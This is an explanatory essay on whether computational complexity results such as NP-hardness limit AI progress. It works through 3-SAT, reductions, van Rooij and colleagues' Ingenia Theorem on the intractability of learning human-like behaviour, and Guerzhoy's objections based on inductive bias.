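# Do computational hardness results set a ceiling on AI progress?

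## What a hardness result proves, and what a ceiling would be

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how quickly that need grows as the problem gets larger. Many of its best-known theorems give reasons to think that certain problems have no fast general method. An AI system is a program running on a computer, so these theorems apply to it too. Some authors have read them as a ceiling on AI, arguing either that machines will never reach human-like intelligence or that they will never improve themselves at a runaway pace. Others answer that a system can keep getting better at hard problems without ever solving them in full. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the mathematics but disagrees about how it bears on intelligence, so following the debate requires knowing fairly exactly what the theorems establish.

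### Problems, instances and running time

The standard example is 3-SAT. Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list under conditions such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". Each guest is a variable with two possible values, each condition mentions three guests, and the question is whether any list satisfies all the conditions. One host's set of conditions is an *instance*, and the *problem* is the same question for every possible set of conditions, of any length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives conference timetables and circuit-board specifications as examples of where such questions arise.

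Complexity theorists classify whole problems rather than single instances. An algorithm solves 3-SAT only if it answers every instance correctly. Its running time at size n is the longest it takes on any instance of that size, called the *worst case*. If the worst case grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the algorithm runs in *polynomial time* and the problem is *tractable*. A running time such as 2ⁿ, which doubles whenever n goes up by one, is *exponential*. A problem with no polynomial-time algorithm is *intractable*.

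The obvious method for 3-SAT is to try every guest list. With 100 guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. There are much faster methods, and according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the record in August 2026 was a growth rate of about 1.307ⁿ, reached through 25 years of refinements to one simple procedure. The procedure takes the variables in random order. If the conditions already force a variable's value, it fills that value in, and otherwise it flips a coin. For 100 variables, 1.307ⁿ is about 4.2 × 10¹¹ steps, or seven minutes at a billion steps a second, ignoring the constant factors that a real program would add.

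| Variables | Trying every assignment (2ⁿ) | The better algorithm (1.307ⁿ) | A polynomial, for comparison (n³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 0.7 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹³ years | 7 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁴³ years | 5.7 million years | 8 milliseconds |

The better algorithm is still exponential. As the bottom row shows, doubling the number of guests increases its running time from seven minutes to millions of years. Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about 10 more variables with exhaustive search and about 26 more with the 1.307ⁿ algorithm. With an n³ algorithm, it could handle instances ten times as large. At 100 variables, switching from exhaustive search to the 1.307ⁿ algorithm saves as much time as using a computer three billion billion times faster.

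### P, NP and the art of translation

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. 3-SAT is in NP because a host who receives a finished guest list only has to read through the conditions once. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble, though anyone can see at a glance that the pieces fit.

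Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that AI had solved a number of famous mathematical problems but not this one.

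The field links its problems through *reductions*, which translate instances of one problem into instances of another. For example, to translate the host's problem into one about networks, draw three points for each condition, one for each way of meeting it: "Ana comes", "Ben comes", "Carl stays away". Draw lines connecting those three points to one another, and connect every pair of points that contradict each other, such as "Ana comes" and "Ana stays away". If there are 400 conditions, ask whether one can pick 400 points with no line between any two of them. Such a pick must take exactly one point from each condition and can't contradict itself, so it gives a valid guest list. Every valid guest list also gives such a pick. A fast method for picking unconnected points in networks, a problem called independent set, would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

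A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that NP-complete problems exist. 3-SAT was one of the first to be found, and the reduction above shows that independent set is NP-hard too. If any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, they all do.

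The label covers very different degrees of difficulty, though, because a translation can weaken the hardness result. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) relates this loss to the size of the translated instance. If the translated instance is about as large as the original, nearly the whole lower bound on running time carries over. If the size squares, as in the standard reduction to finding a round trip through a flat, map-like network, a bound of about 2ⁿ for 3-SAT supports only about 2 to the power √n for the new problem, which is about a thousand steps at n = 100.

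### Conditional results, unconditional results and undecidability

Proving that a problem is NP-hard doesn't require any unproven assumption, but concluding that it has no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming that P ≠ NP. Most hardness results that come up in arguments about AI are conditional in this way, on P ≠ NP or on a stronger conjecture. A few are unconditional. For example, deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and mathematicians have proved that some of those problems can't be solved in polynomial time. This problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

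Undecidability is a different kind of limit from intractability, though the two are often confused. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it in any amount of time. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to practically every general question about what a program computes. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), classes such theorems as limits of deduction and puts intractability in a separate category. A length limit can turn an undecidable problem into a question of intractability. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, but a computer can decide whether it has one of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. Kurt Gödel pointed this out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann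 and asked how much faster than exhaustive search a machine could be. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, treats the letter as an early statement of the P versus NP problem.

### What a hardness result leaves open

If a task is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance of it exactly in polynomial time. NP-hardness alone does not rule out algorithms that solve only some instances, give approximate answers, or take longer than polynomial time.

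- Most instances may be easy. A worst-case theorem can hold because of a small number of nasty inputs. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, tell their students at MIT that programs often solve satisfiability problems very efficiently in practice, although some practical instances still send those programs into exponential time. Hardness on average takes a separate argument. Most theorists believe that some NP problems have it, and modern cryptography depends on their being right.
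- An approximate answer may be cheap. Finding the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network is NP-hard, yet a simple polynomial-time algorithm always finds a set at most twice that size. (For some other problems even a rough approximation is NP-hard.)
- The sizes that matter may be small. The theorems describe growth as n goes to infinity, and strictly speaking nothing follows from them about n = 10,000.
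- Constant factors can swamp the growth rate. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps counts as exponential, but at a million variables it would finish in two steps. The reverse happens too. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 grow more slowly than 1.307ⁿ, but Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's overtakes the older methods only beyond 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.
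- The instances may have special structure. If each of the host's conditions mentions two guests and not three, the problem drops into P. "Ana or Ben" then means that if Ana stays away Ben must come, and the host can follow such chains of consequences until they either close up or contradict each other.
- The assumption underneath may be false. P ≠ NP has held up so far. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had built a large body of further results, did not.

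*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues against reading these theorems as a limit on AI. It covers most of the same gaps and adds a non-mathematical one, which is that people can change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly does fine once someone paints lines on the floor.

Aaronson goes through much the same list of complaints and concedes that they have some merit, but insists that they give nobody "a license to dismiss complexity-theoretic arguments whenever we dislike them". Growth rates could in principle be badly misleading about practice, but mostly they aren't. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* says there are very few problems in P for which further work has failed to bring the constant below 1,000 and the exponent below 7. Someone who thinks that a particular hardness result is irrelevant to a particular task should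 be able to name the specific gap between the two.

### Three things "ceiling" can mean

A ceiling here means a level of capability that no feasible system can pass. People who use complexity theory to argue that AI progress is limited have at least three such levels in mind, and an argument for one does little to support the others.

The most ambitious version of a ceiling would rule out human-level general intelligence. Aaronson argues that undecidability cannot establish one. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other has a mind. A table listing every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply for each, would be far too big for the universe but still finite, so a program that converses like a person exists in principle. Anyone arguing that machines must remain below human level therefore has to appeal to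 the resources such a program would need. They might claim that every such program is about as inefficient as the table. Or they might grant that an efficient program exists but claim that finding it would take astronomical effort, a variant Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai. The Ingenia Theorem, a proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, is an argument of this second kind.

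Intractable problems are hard for people too. Aaronson writes that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that all experience suggests it is at least as hard for humans as for computers. Nobody factors 400-digit numbers in their head, for example. So the hardness of 3-SAT does not by itself show that people can do anything machines can't. To establish a ceiling at the human level, one has to show that people can do something that machines could do, or learn to do, only with an infeasible amount of computation.

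For other authors, the ceiling is a limit on the speed of self-improvement. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, explicitly treats this as a separate claim. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that it would go on to improve itself exponentially fast, citing computational complexity as one of several reasons. Machines could still outdo people at everything under such a limit, as long as each improvement arrived slowly enough.

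The most modest version of the ceiling claim concerns particular tasks. A system might be superhuman in general and still be unable to break a certain cipher or play perfect chess on an enormous board. The difficulty is matching the formal problem to the task people care about. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argued that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of one of the central goals of mathematics, because finding proofs has high computational complexity. In November 2026, Fortnow pointed on the blog Computational Complexity to a computer-generated formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. He admitted that a few years earlier he had not imagined that AI models would soon find proofs themselves. The complexity of deciding arbitrary statements has not changed since 2024, but the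 paper's argument relied on the mistaken premise that this complexity measures how hard it is to prove the theorems mathematicians actually want.

### Why a rising cost is not yet a ceiling

Exponential growth means that each step takes more computing than the last, which is easily mistaken for a limit on the number of steps. With the 1.307ⁿ algorithm for 3-SAT, a thousandfold increase in computing makes it possible to handle 26 more variables, and each further thousandfold increase adds another 26. The computing required soon becomes enormous, but adding more always allows larger problems to be solved.

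Walsh gives an example of what a real ceiling would look like. If every generation of a self-improving system gains half as much as the generation before, the system can improve forever and never get beyond double its starting level. That is correct, but it depends entirely on the halving. Suppose the gains are instead one half of the starting level, then a third, then a quarter, then a fifth. These gains also shrink every time, but their sum has no limit, so the system eventually passes any level, although it needs about 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting level. Diminishing returns can occur with or without a ceiling, and we can't work out how fast returns diminish just from knowing that a problem is hard.

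A hardness result implies a ceiling only when combined with another premise, most obviously that computing resources are limited. At 1,000 variables, the 1.307ⁿ algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 10¹¹⁶ steps in the worst case, more than any computer we could build will perform. If no much better method exists at that size, no feasible system, superintelligent or not, can solve every 1,000-variable instance of 3-SAT. That is a ceiling on a particular task. It would also be a ceiling on intelligence or self-improvement only if either required solving all of those instances exactly.

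## The argument that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

The Ingenia Theorem is the best-known attempt to derive a limit on human-level AI from complexity theory, and it concerns the task of finding a human-like program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) prove the theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* and conclude from it that nobody will build a human-like mind by machine learning in the foreseeable future.

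The paper responds to a claim, made by some AI companies and researchers at the time, that machine learning would inevitably and soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that such a system is possible in principle but deny that this makes it feasible in practice. They think it astronomically unlikely that any system built "within the next few decades or so" will be anything like a human mind.

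### An engineer with every advantage

The argument starts from a thought experiment in which Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer, wants to build a program that behaves as people do. Ingenia collects examples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it, for example a question from a stranger on a train and the person's reply, and trains a program on them.

The thought experiment removes difficulties that real engineers face. Engineers train largely on text scraped from the internet and stripped of its context, and they rarely know who wrote a passage or what prompted it. Even deciding where one behaviour stops and the next begins is a research problem. Ingenia instead gets random, unbiased samples of human behaviour without noise or errors. Ingenia may use any present or future learning method and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. The program needs to resemble a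 human only very slightly, and the method may fail nearly every time.

These generous assumptions make the conclusion stronger, because a task that is infeasible with perfect data is also infeasible for someone who must clean the data first. The guarantee that a program exists follows from *computationalism*, the view that human thinking is a form of computation, which van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument. If people's behaviour comes from a computation, at least one program that produces it already exists.

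### The task in symbols

The formal version of Ingenia's task is called AI-by-Learning. Its input is a size limit K and a way of sampling from a distribution D. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, that chooses human-like behaviour more often than chance:

Pr [ A(s) ∈ Bₛ ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that, in a situation s drawn from D, the program does something a person might do. The right side is the success rate of choosing at random, plus a small margin. The method has to produce a program that meets this condition with probability at least δ(n). The examples in the table are invented to give a sense of scale.

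| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Length of the description of a situation, in bits | 1,000, or about 125 characters of text |
| D | Distribution that supplies pairs of a situation and a behaviour | Questions, each with a reply that somebody gave |
| B | All possible behaviours | 1,024 candidate replies |
| Bₛ | Behaviours that a person might show in situation s | 8 of the 1,024 |
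| K | Largest program Ingenia can store, in bits | 1.6 × 10¹¹, enough for ten billion 16-bit numbers |
| ε(n) | Required margin over chance | 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points |
| δ(n) | Required probability that the method works | 1/n, or one attempt in a thousand |

In this example, a program that picks replies at random makes a human-like choice 0.78% of the time. Ingenia's program has to do so 0.88% of the time, or ten more times in every 10,000 situations. Training is allowed to fail in 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Such a program would be worthless by ordinary engineering standards.

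The theorem covers even lower margins and success probabilities, provided that both are *non-negligible*, meaning that each stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed power d once n is large enough. A margin of 1/n¹⁰⁰ is therefore covered, but 1/2ⁿ is not, because it eventually falls below 1/nᵈ for every d.

Ingenia's programming language must also be rich enough to express simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines, which rules out classes of program too trivial to capture human thinking. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that human thought requires a richer language, but the proof does not need one. They also let Ingenia consider only programs that run in polynomial time. The theorem therefore holds even if the finished program runs efficiently, because the difficulty is in finding it.

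The definition measures resemblance to people, not skill. If no person could multiply two 100-digit numbers on the spot, a program that did so would count as wrong in that situation. Taken literally, the theorem does not rule out a machine that outperforms people without behaving like them. Van Rooij and colleagues use "human-like" and "human-level" more or less interchangeably, but the formal problem covers only human-like systems.

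### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human minds. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe it as "somewhat unnatural". Its input is a size limit k and a source of samples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. The source comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x without ever making a mistake.
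- No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin flip.

The problem is to decide which case holds. In the second case, no program's accuracy is noticeably above one half, meaning that none exceeds it by more than 1 divided by 2 to the power n¹⁻ᶜ, where c is any constant between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and c = ½, this margin is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard to tell perfect prediction from guesswork when learning programs. This settled a question open since 1991, when Ko showed that one very common style of proof could not establish such a result.

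Hirahara's construction uses *secret sharing*, a way of splitting a secret among several people so that only certain groups can recover it. Suppose the rule is "(Ana or Ben) and (Ben or Carl)". Ben can recover the secret alone, and Ana and Carl can recover it together, but Ana alone learns nothing. For long rules of this kind, finding the smallest group that can recover the secret is NP-hard, and so is finding one reasonably close to that size.

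To turn this into a prediction problem, we give each person a long random key that stays the same throughout. For each sample, we pick a new secret bit, split it into shares, and lock each person's share with that person's key. The string x consists of all the locked shares, and y is the secret bit.

A program that contains Ben's key can unlock Ben's share and read off y every time. A program without a full set of keys for any sufficient group does no better than guessing, because the shares it can't unlock look like random noise to it. Random keys cannot be compressed, so a program that contains five keys has to be about five keys long. A short program can therefore predict perfectly if a small group can recover the secret, but no short program can do better than guessing if every sufficient group is much larger. Anyone who could solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently could tell which case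 holds, and so could solve an NP-hard problem.

The size limit is essential to this construction. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily finds *some* rule that fits the samples. The hard part is determining whether a short program could do the same. An engineer who could store a much longer program could easily handle these particular samples. Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as Ingenia's available memory and allow Ingenia to buy more, but buying more produces a new instance of AI-by-Learning with a larger K, and the general problem remains as hard as before.

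### From a learner to a contradiction

Now suppose that Ingenia has a polynomial-time method that solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string x as a situation and the bit y as the behaviour a human would show in it. With two possible behaviours and one correct answer, chance is one half. Set K equal to k.
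2. Give Ingenia's method access to the samples and let it produce a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and count its correct predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, each run of Ingenia's method succeeds with probability at least δ(n). If n = 100, δ(n) = 1/n² and ε(n) = 1/n, then one run in 10,000 yields a program that is right 51% of the time. After n³ runs, or a million, the probability that all of them have failed is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Testing each program on a million fresh samples is enough to distinguish 51% from 50%, since the halfway point of 50.5% is ten standard deviations from either. The whole procedure takes a million runs and a trillion test predictions, which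 is a lot of work but grows only as a fixed power of n.

If no program of at most k bits beats chance, Ingenia's method can't produce one that does, because it only produces programs within that limit. Its best program will score about one half, and the procedure will correctly output that there is nothing to find. The guarantee that a suitable program exists doesn't help in this case, but the procedure doesn't need it, because it relies on the method only when there is a perfect program.

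So a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable too. By Hirahara's theorem, Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such method can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how Ingenia's method works, so it applies to neural networks, evolutionary search and techniques not yet invented. It even applies to a method that succeeds rarely and by a slight margin, because running the method repeatedly and testing the results gives a reliable answer.

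### What "intractable" rests on

The Ingenia Theorem needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Hirahara's reduction chooses its keys at random, and the procedure above draws random samples, so together they yield a randomized algorithm with a small probability of error. BPP is the class of problems that such algorithms solve in polynomial time. If Ingenia's method existed, every problem in NP would be in BPP, so the theorem assumes that at least one problem in NP is outside BPP.

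Few theorists would object to that assumption. Most expect that coin flips never turn an intractable problem into a tractable one, in which case the assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect the assumption, but it does affect how much one can conclude about the resources needed. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations will consume an "astronomical" amount of resources, and they describe AI's errors as exponential in number. The assumption about BPP implies only that the time needed by any method that always works outgrows every polynomial. Such growth can be much slower than exponential, and the theorem gives no figure for any particular n.

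The theorem is also a worst-case result. It implies that no efficient method works for every distribution D, and the distributions used to prove this consist of locked shares of random secrets. Van Rooij and colleagues apply the conclusion to the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy disputes this step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), arguing that the right built-in assumptions can make structured patterns learnable even when arbitrary ones are not.

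### Decoys

By 2024, machine learning had already produced systems that converse much as people do, which was the obvious objection to the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that many systems seem impressively human-like, and that some can even fool people into thinking they are sentient, but they argue that the theorem predicts this.

Every existing AI system, they point out, was produced by a process that finished. Either that process was tractable, or someone stopped it early when it would otherwise have run infeasibly long. Neither kind of process can solve an intractable problem, so existing systems must fall short of even Ingenia's low bar, and their apparent resemblance to humans must be superficial. The paper calls such systems "decoys".

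A system that fails such an easy test can still look convincing, partly because the theorem allows success when n is small. A method may do well on simple situations and then fail as they become more complicated. With descriptions of 1,000 bits there are already about 10³⁰¹ possible situations, and no tester will ever see more than a tiny fraction of them. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that the errors outside that fraction cannot be kept small, and that however much AI improves it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". That many errors would be compatible with a low error rate, since a program that erred in one situation out of a million would still be wrong in about 10²⁹⁵ of them. Their claim that AI systems do not capture the distribution of human behaviour "even approximately" is more damaging, because it is about rates.

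They also blame how the field measures progress. When researchers report that a model beats the previous best on some dataset, readers take this to mean that the model is accurate. But a score is always relative to a dataset and a metric, and a model can set records for years without getting close to human behaviour in general. For example, they cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that abilities often seemed to emerge suddenly in larger language models because of the metric researchers chose. They also cite Dentella and colleagues, who found that language models did badly on less common features of language, and a study by Adolfi and colleagues of where neural networks fail to match human speech recognition. All three studies date from 2023, so the models they tested are several generations old.

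Van Rooij and colleagues generalise from such cases, predicting that claims of human-likeness will keep appearing and that rigorous tests will keep refuting them. They write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This position is difficult to refute by experiment, because a good result can always be attributed to a weak test. They are so confident only because they think the question has already been settled mathematically, so the decoy argument can be no stronger than the step from arbitrary distributions to human behaviour.

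### Building a mind in pieces

Perhaps Ingenia could divide the work among teams. One might build a program that sees, another a program that understands speech, and a third a program that plans. A final team could then join them together. Engineers handle most large projects this way, and each part looks much more manageable than a whole mind.

Van Rooij and colleagues answer with a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that building each part and joining the parts were both tractable. Then doing one after the other would be a tractable way to build the whole, since a modest number of polynomial-time steps takes polynomial time in total. The Ingenia Theorem rules that out, so if the parts are tractable to build, joining them must be intractable. The same reasoning applies to training a model in stages, such as first on text, then on human feedback, and then on practice problems. The stages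 together form a single method, and the theorem covers every method.

Van Rooij and colleagues go further and argue that language, reasoning and perception are each as intractable to learn from data as the mind as a whole. They don't object to programs that play chess, which has a fixed board, a limited number of pieces and a small set of rules. But a human chess player can also work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and years later put the scene in a novel. In their view, language, reasoning and perception are similarly open-ended, because each can draw on any subject and has to deal with an unlimited range of situations.

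The first argument is more secure than the second. It is valid, and anyone who accepts that the theorem applies to human behaviour has to accept it. The second depends on a psychological claim, that abilities such as perception are as open-ended as thought in general. It also excludes far more, because if it is right, nobody can build even a human-like listener by machine learning.

### What the argument grants

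This argument assumes computationalism, unlike the many arguments against machine intelligence which hold that human thought involves something no computer could have. Van Rooij has long defended the stronger view that the computations behind human thinking are tractable. The Ingenia Theorem is compatible with that view, because a program that thinks like a person might run easily on ordinary hardware and still be hard to find.

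The paper compares human-like AI to flying pigs, which, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked, are also possible in principle. It leaves room for narrow systems that work within a fixed set of problems, and for AI as a branch of psychology, which much of the paper advocates. In the field's early decades, researchers such as Herbert Simon used computers to develop theories of human thinking as well as to build clever machines, and van Rooij and colleagues want to revive the first aim.

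They reject an outlook they call "makeism". Makeists believe that people can build a mind in a computer and that building one would be enough to explain it. Some also believe that a mind cannot be explained without building one. The Ingenia Theorem is supposed to refute the belief that people can build a mind, and without that belief the others offer cognitive science no way forward.

Computation can still be used to reason about minds. A psychologist can define an ability such as making decisions as a formal problem, stating which inputs lead to which outputs, and then ask how hard that problem is. If the problem is intractable, people cannot be solving it in general, and the theory needs revision. Complexity theory can thus constrain theories of the mind without anyone having to build a mind. Van Rooij and colleagues also approve of computer simulations as thought experiments, provided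 nobody mistakes the simulation for what it represents.

### The 2026 version for psychologists

Van Rooij and Guest restated the argument in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026). The article contains no new proof. It takes the intractability of human-level AI as established and warns psychologists against several uses of AI that had since become popular, such as running experiments on language models in place of human participants. If the models are decoys, these experiments study the models rather than people.

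The 2024 paper spoke of the next few decades, but the new article makes the stronger claim that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't imply any such date. Deriving one would require knowing how large n is for human-level situations and how many steps the best possible method needs at that size, and neither publication tries to establish this.

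Other arguments in the article would still hold even if the theorem had no bearing on human behaviour. People made accurate tide tables long before they understood the moon's gravity, but the tables did not explain the tides. (The comparison also appears in a news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works.) Similarly, a system that predicted human behaviour perfectly might reveal nothing about how the mind produces it. A correlation between activity inside a model and activity in the brain is not enough to explain the mind either. One could match the parts of a digital clock to those of an analogue clock, since both keep the same time, but they work quite differently.

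The article also applies the intractability argument to theories of minds. Van Rooij and Guest argue that generating good explanations of human abilities is itself intractable, citing earlier work by Rich and colleagues and the Ingenia Theorem, and conclude that cognitive science cannot be automated. Human scientists have no efficient procedure for generating these explanations either. On this view, they can only propose theories, many of them badly wrong, and slowly and carefully work out where each one fails.

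## Objections to that proof, and what above-chance performance shows

The Ingenia Theorem is correct about learning from examples, but Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that it is not a theorem about people. He makes this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, which *Computational Brain & Behavior* accepted in 2026. The same journal had published the theorem.

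### Two distributions with one name

The symbol D has two meanings in the paper by van Rooij and colleagues. In the story of Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D comes from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and may consist of locked shares of random secrets. The proof reaches its contradiction only if Ingenia's method works on the locked shares. A method that learns human behaviour might well fail on them, in which case the proof does not rule it out.

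Human behaviour has a lot of structure that locked shares lack. When people play chess, for example, their moves follow the rules of chess. Natural images, which make up many of the situations people respond to, have a hierarchical structure. Guerzhoy argues that facts like these rule out many distributions before a learner has seen any data. The theorem establishes that no efficient method works for every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions can't be learned from examples. Hirahara's result reaches that conclusion from a weaker assumption.

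Satisfiability can also be hard in general but easy in particular cases. Someone who argued from the hardness of 3-SAT that hosts can't draw up guest lists would still have to show that hosts face hard instances, rather than, for example, ones where each condition mentions only two guests.

Guerzhoy also offers a *reductio ad absurdum*. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs that people sorted into a thousand categories, so it is a small sample of human behaviour. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same. By that reasoning, nobody could train a program to label ImageNet photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network whose five best guesses included the right label about 85% of the time, compared with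 0.5% for five random guesses.

The theorem concerns what happens as n grows, whereas ImageNet has a fixed size. But the systems that van Rooij and colleagues call decoys also work at fixed sizes, so if that means the theorem has no consequences for ImageNet, it has none for those systems either.

### Inductive bias

Much of the 2012 network's success came from assumptions its designers built in. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so what it learns about a cat's ear in one corner also applies in the others. Such assumptions make up a method's *inductive bias*, and no method can learn without one.

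Suppose a learner has to predict one bit from a string of three bits, and has seen the answers for six of the eight possible strings. There are four possible combinations of answers for the remaining two strings. Every prediction rule gets exactly one of the two right on average across those four combinations. The *No Free Lunch* theorems generalise this result, showing that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible patterns. A learner does better than guessing only if some patterns are likelier than others and its bias favours the likely ones.

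The Ingenia Theorem goes further, because it covers cases in which a short program predicts the data perfectly. The examples then contain enough information, and only the computation is infeasible. Even so, a different bias can turn an infeasible learning problem into an easy one. In the subset parity problem, the learner must predict whether a string of n bits has an odd or even number of ones at a fixed, secret set of positions. *The subset parity learning problem* discusses a proof that gradient-based learning, the usual way of training neural networks, can't solve this in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination solves it easily from slightly more than n error-free examples. We can't infer from either result how well either method would learn to hold a conversation.

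Nobody has proved that human behaviour suits the biases of neural networks, or of any other method engineers will find. Guerzhoy grants that we may never discover a good bias for human-like AI, but knows of no proof that we can't.

### What a repaired proof would need

Repairing the proof would require translating a hard problem into the problem of learning human behaviour. That requires a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy allows that researchers might be able to check such a translation empirically, but the proof would then no longer be purely mathematical.

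One could also try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms. If some human behaviour consists of the outputs of arbitrary programs, that behaviour might be as hard to learn as anything in the proof. Guerzhoy doubts that this works. People have limited working memory, so they use pen and paper for anything complicated. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way. Without those notes, it may be hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, no learner can predict what someone will write when encrypting a message with a secret random key as long as the message, but no one would expect a human-like AI to do that. People may also execute only algorithms close to ones they already know, in which case training data containing code for those algorithms could make the task tractable.

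Another objection is that a hardness theorem needs an infinite family of targets, and human behaviour is only one. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some finite program produces human behaviour. If K is large enough to hold that program, a method that ignores its data and prints the program solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost instantly. An engineer who doesn't know which program to print can't use this method, but complexity theory still counts it as an algorithm. The problem is therefore formally tractable for a single fixed target, no matter how hard it is for anyone to solve. A repaired proof might consider all possible human-like species, but it would then have to explain why failure on some of them implies failure on ours.

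Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### Two replies from the paper

The original paper contains material for two replies. One is in its appendix, which, as Guerzhoy quotes it, requires Ingenia's method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof is valid with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any pattern that can be sampled efficiently, which is much more than an engineer needs to imitate people. Even people can't do this, since nobody can see the secret bit by looking at locked shares.

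The other reply places the burden of proof on the optimists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-like AI inevitable must prove that a tractable method for finding it exists, and also that they have one. That is a reasonable demand to make of a company that presents AGI as a certainty, but it is a much higher standard than engineers usually meet. Before they trained their network, Krizhevsky and colleagues had no proof that it would learn to classify photographs. And if nobody can meet the demand, the question stays open, because the conclusion Van Rooij and colleagues draw requires a proof that no method works, which is more than the lack of a proof that one does.

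### Human beings as a counterexample

A simpler objection is that human minds exist, so producing one can't be intractable. The usual answer is that the theorem concerns only the difficulty of finding a mind, which is different from the difficulty of running one.

But human minds did evolve, and Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks minds are physical. If P ≠ NP would make it intractable to produce organisms with human-level language, then their evolution on Earth means that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe, and concludes that assuming P ≠ NP in this debate may beg the question.

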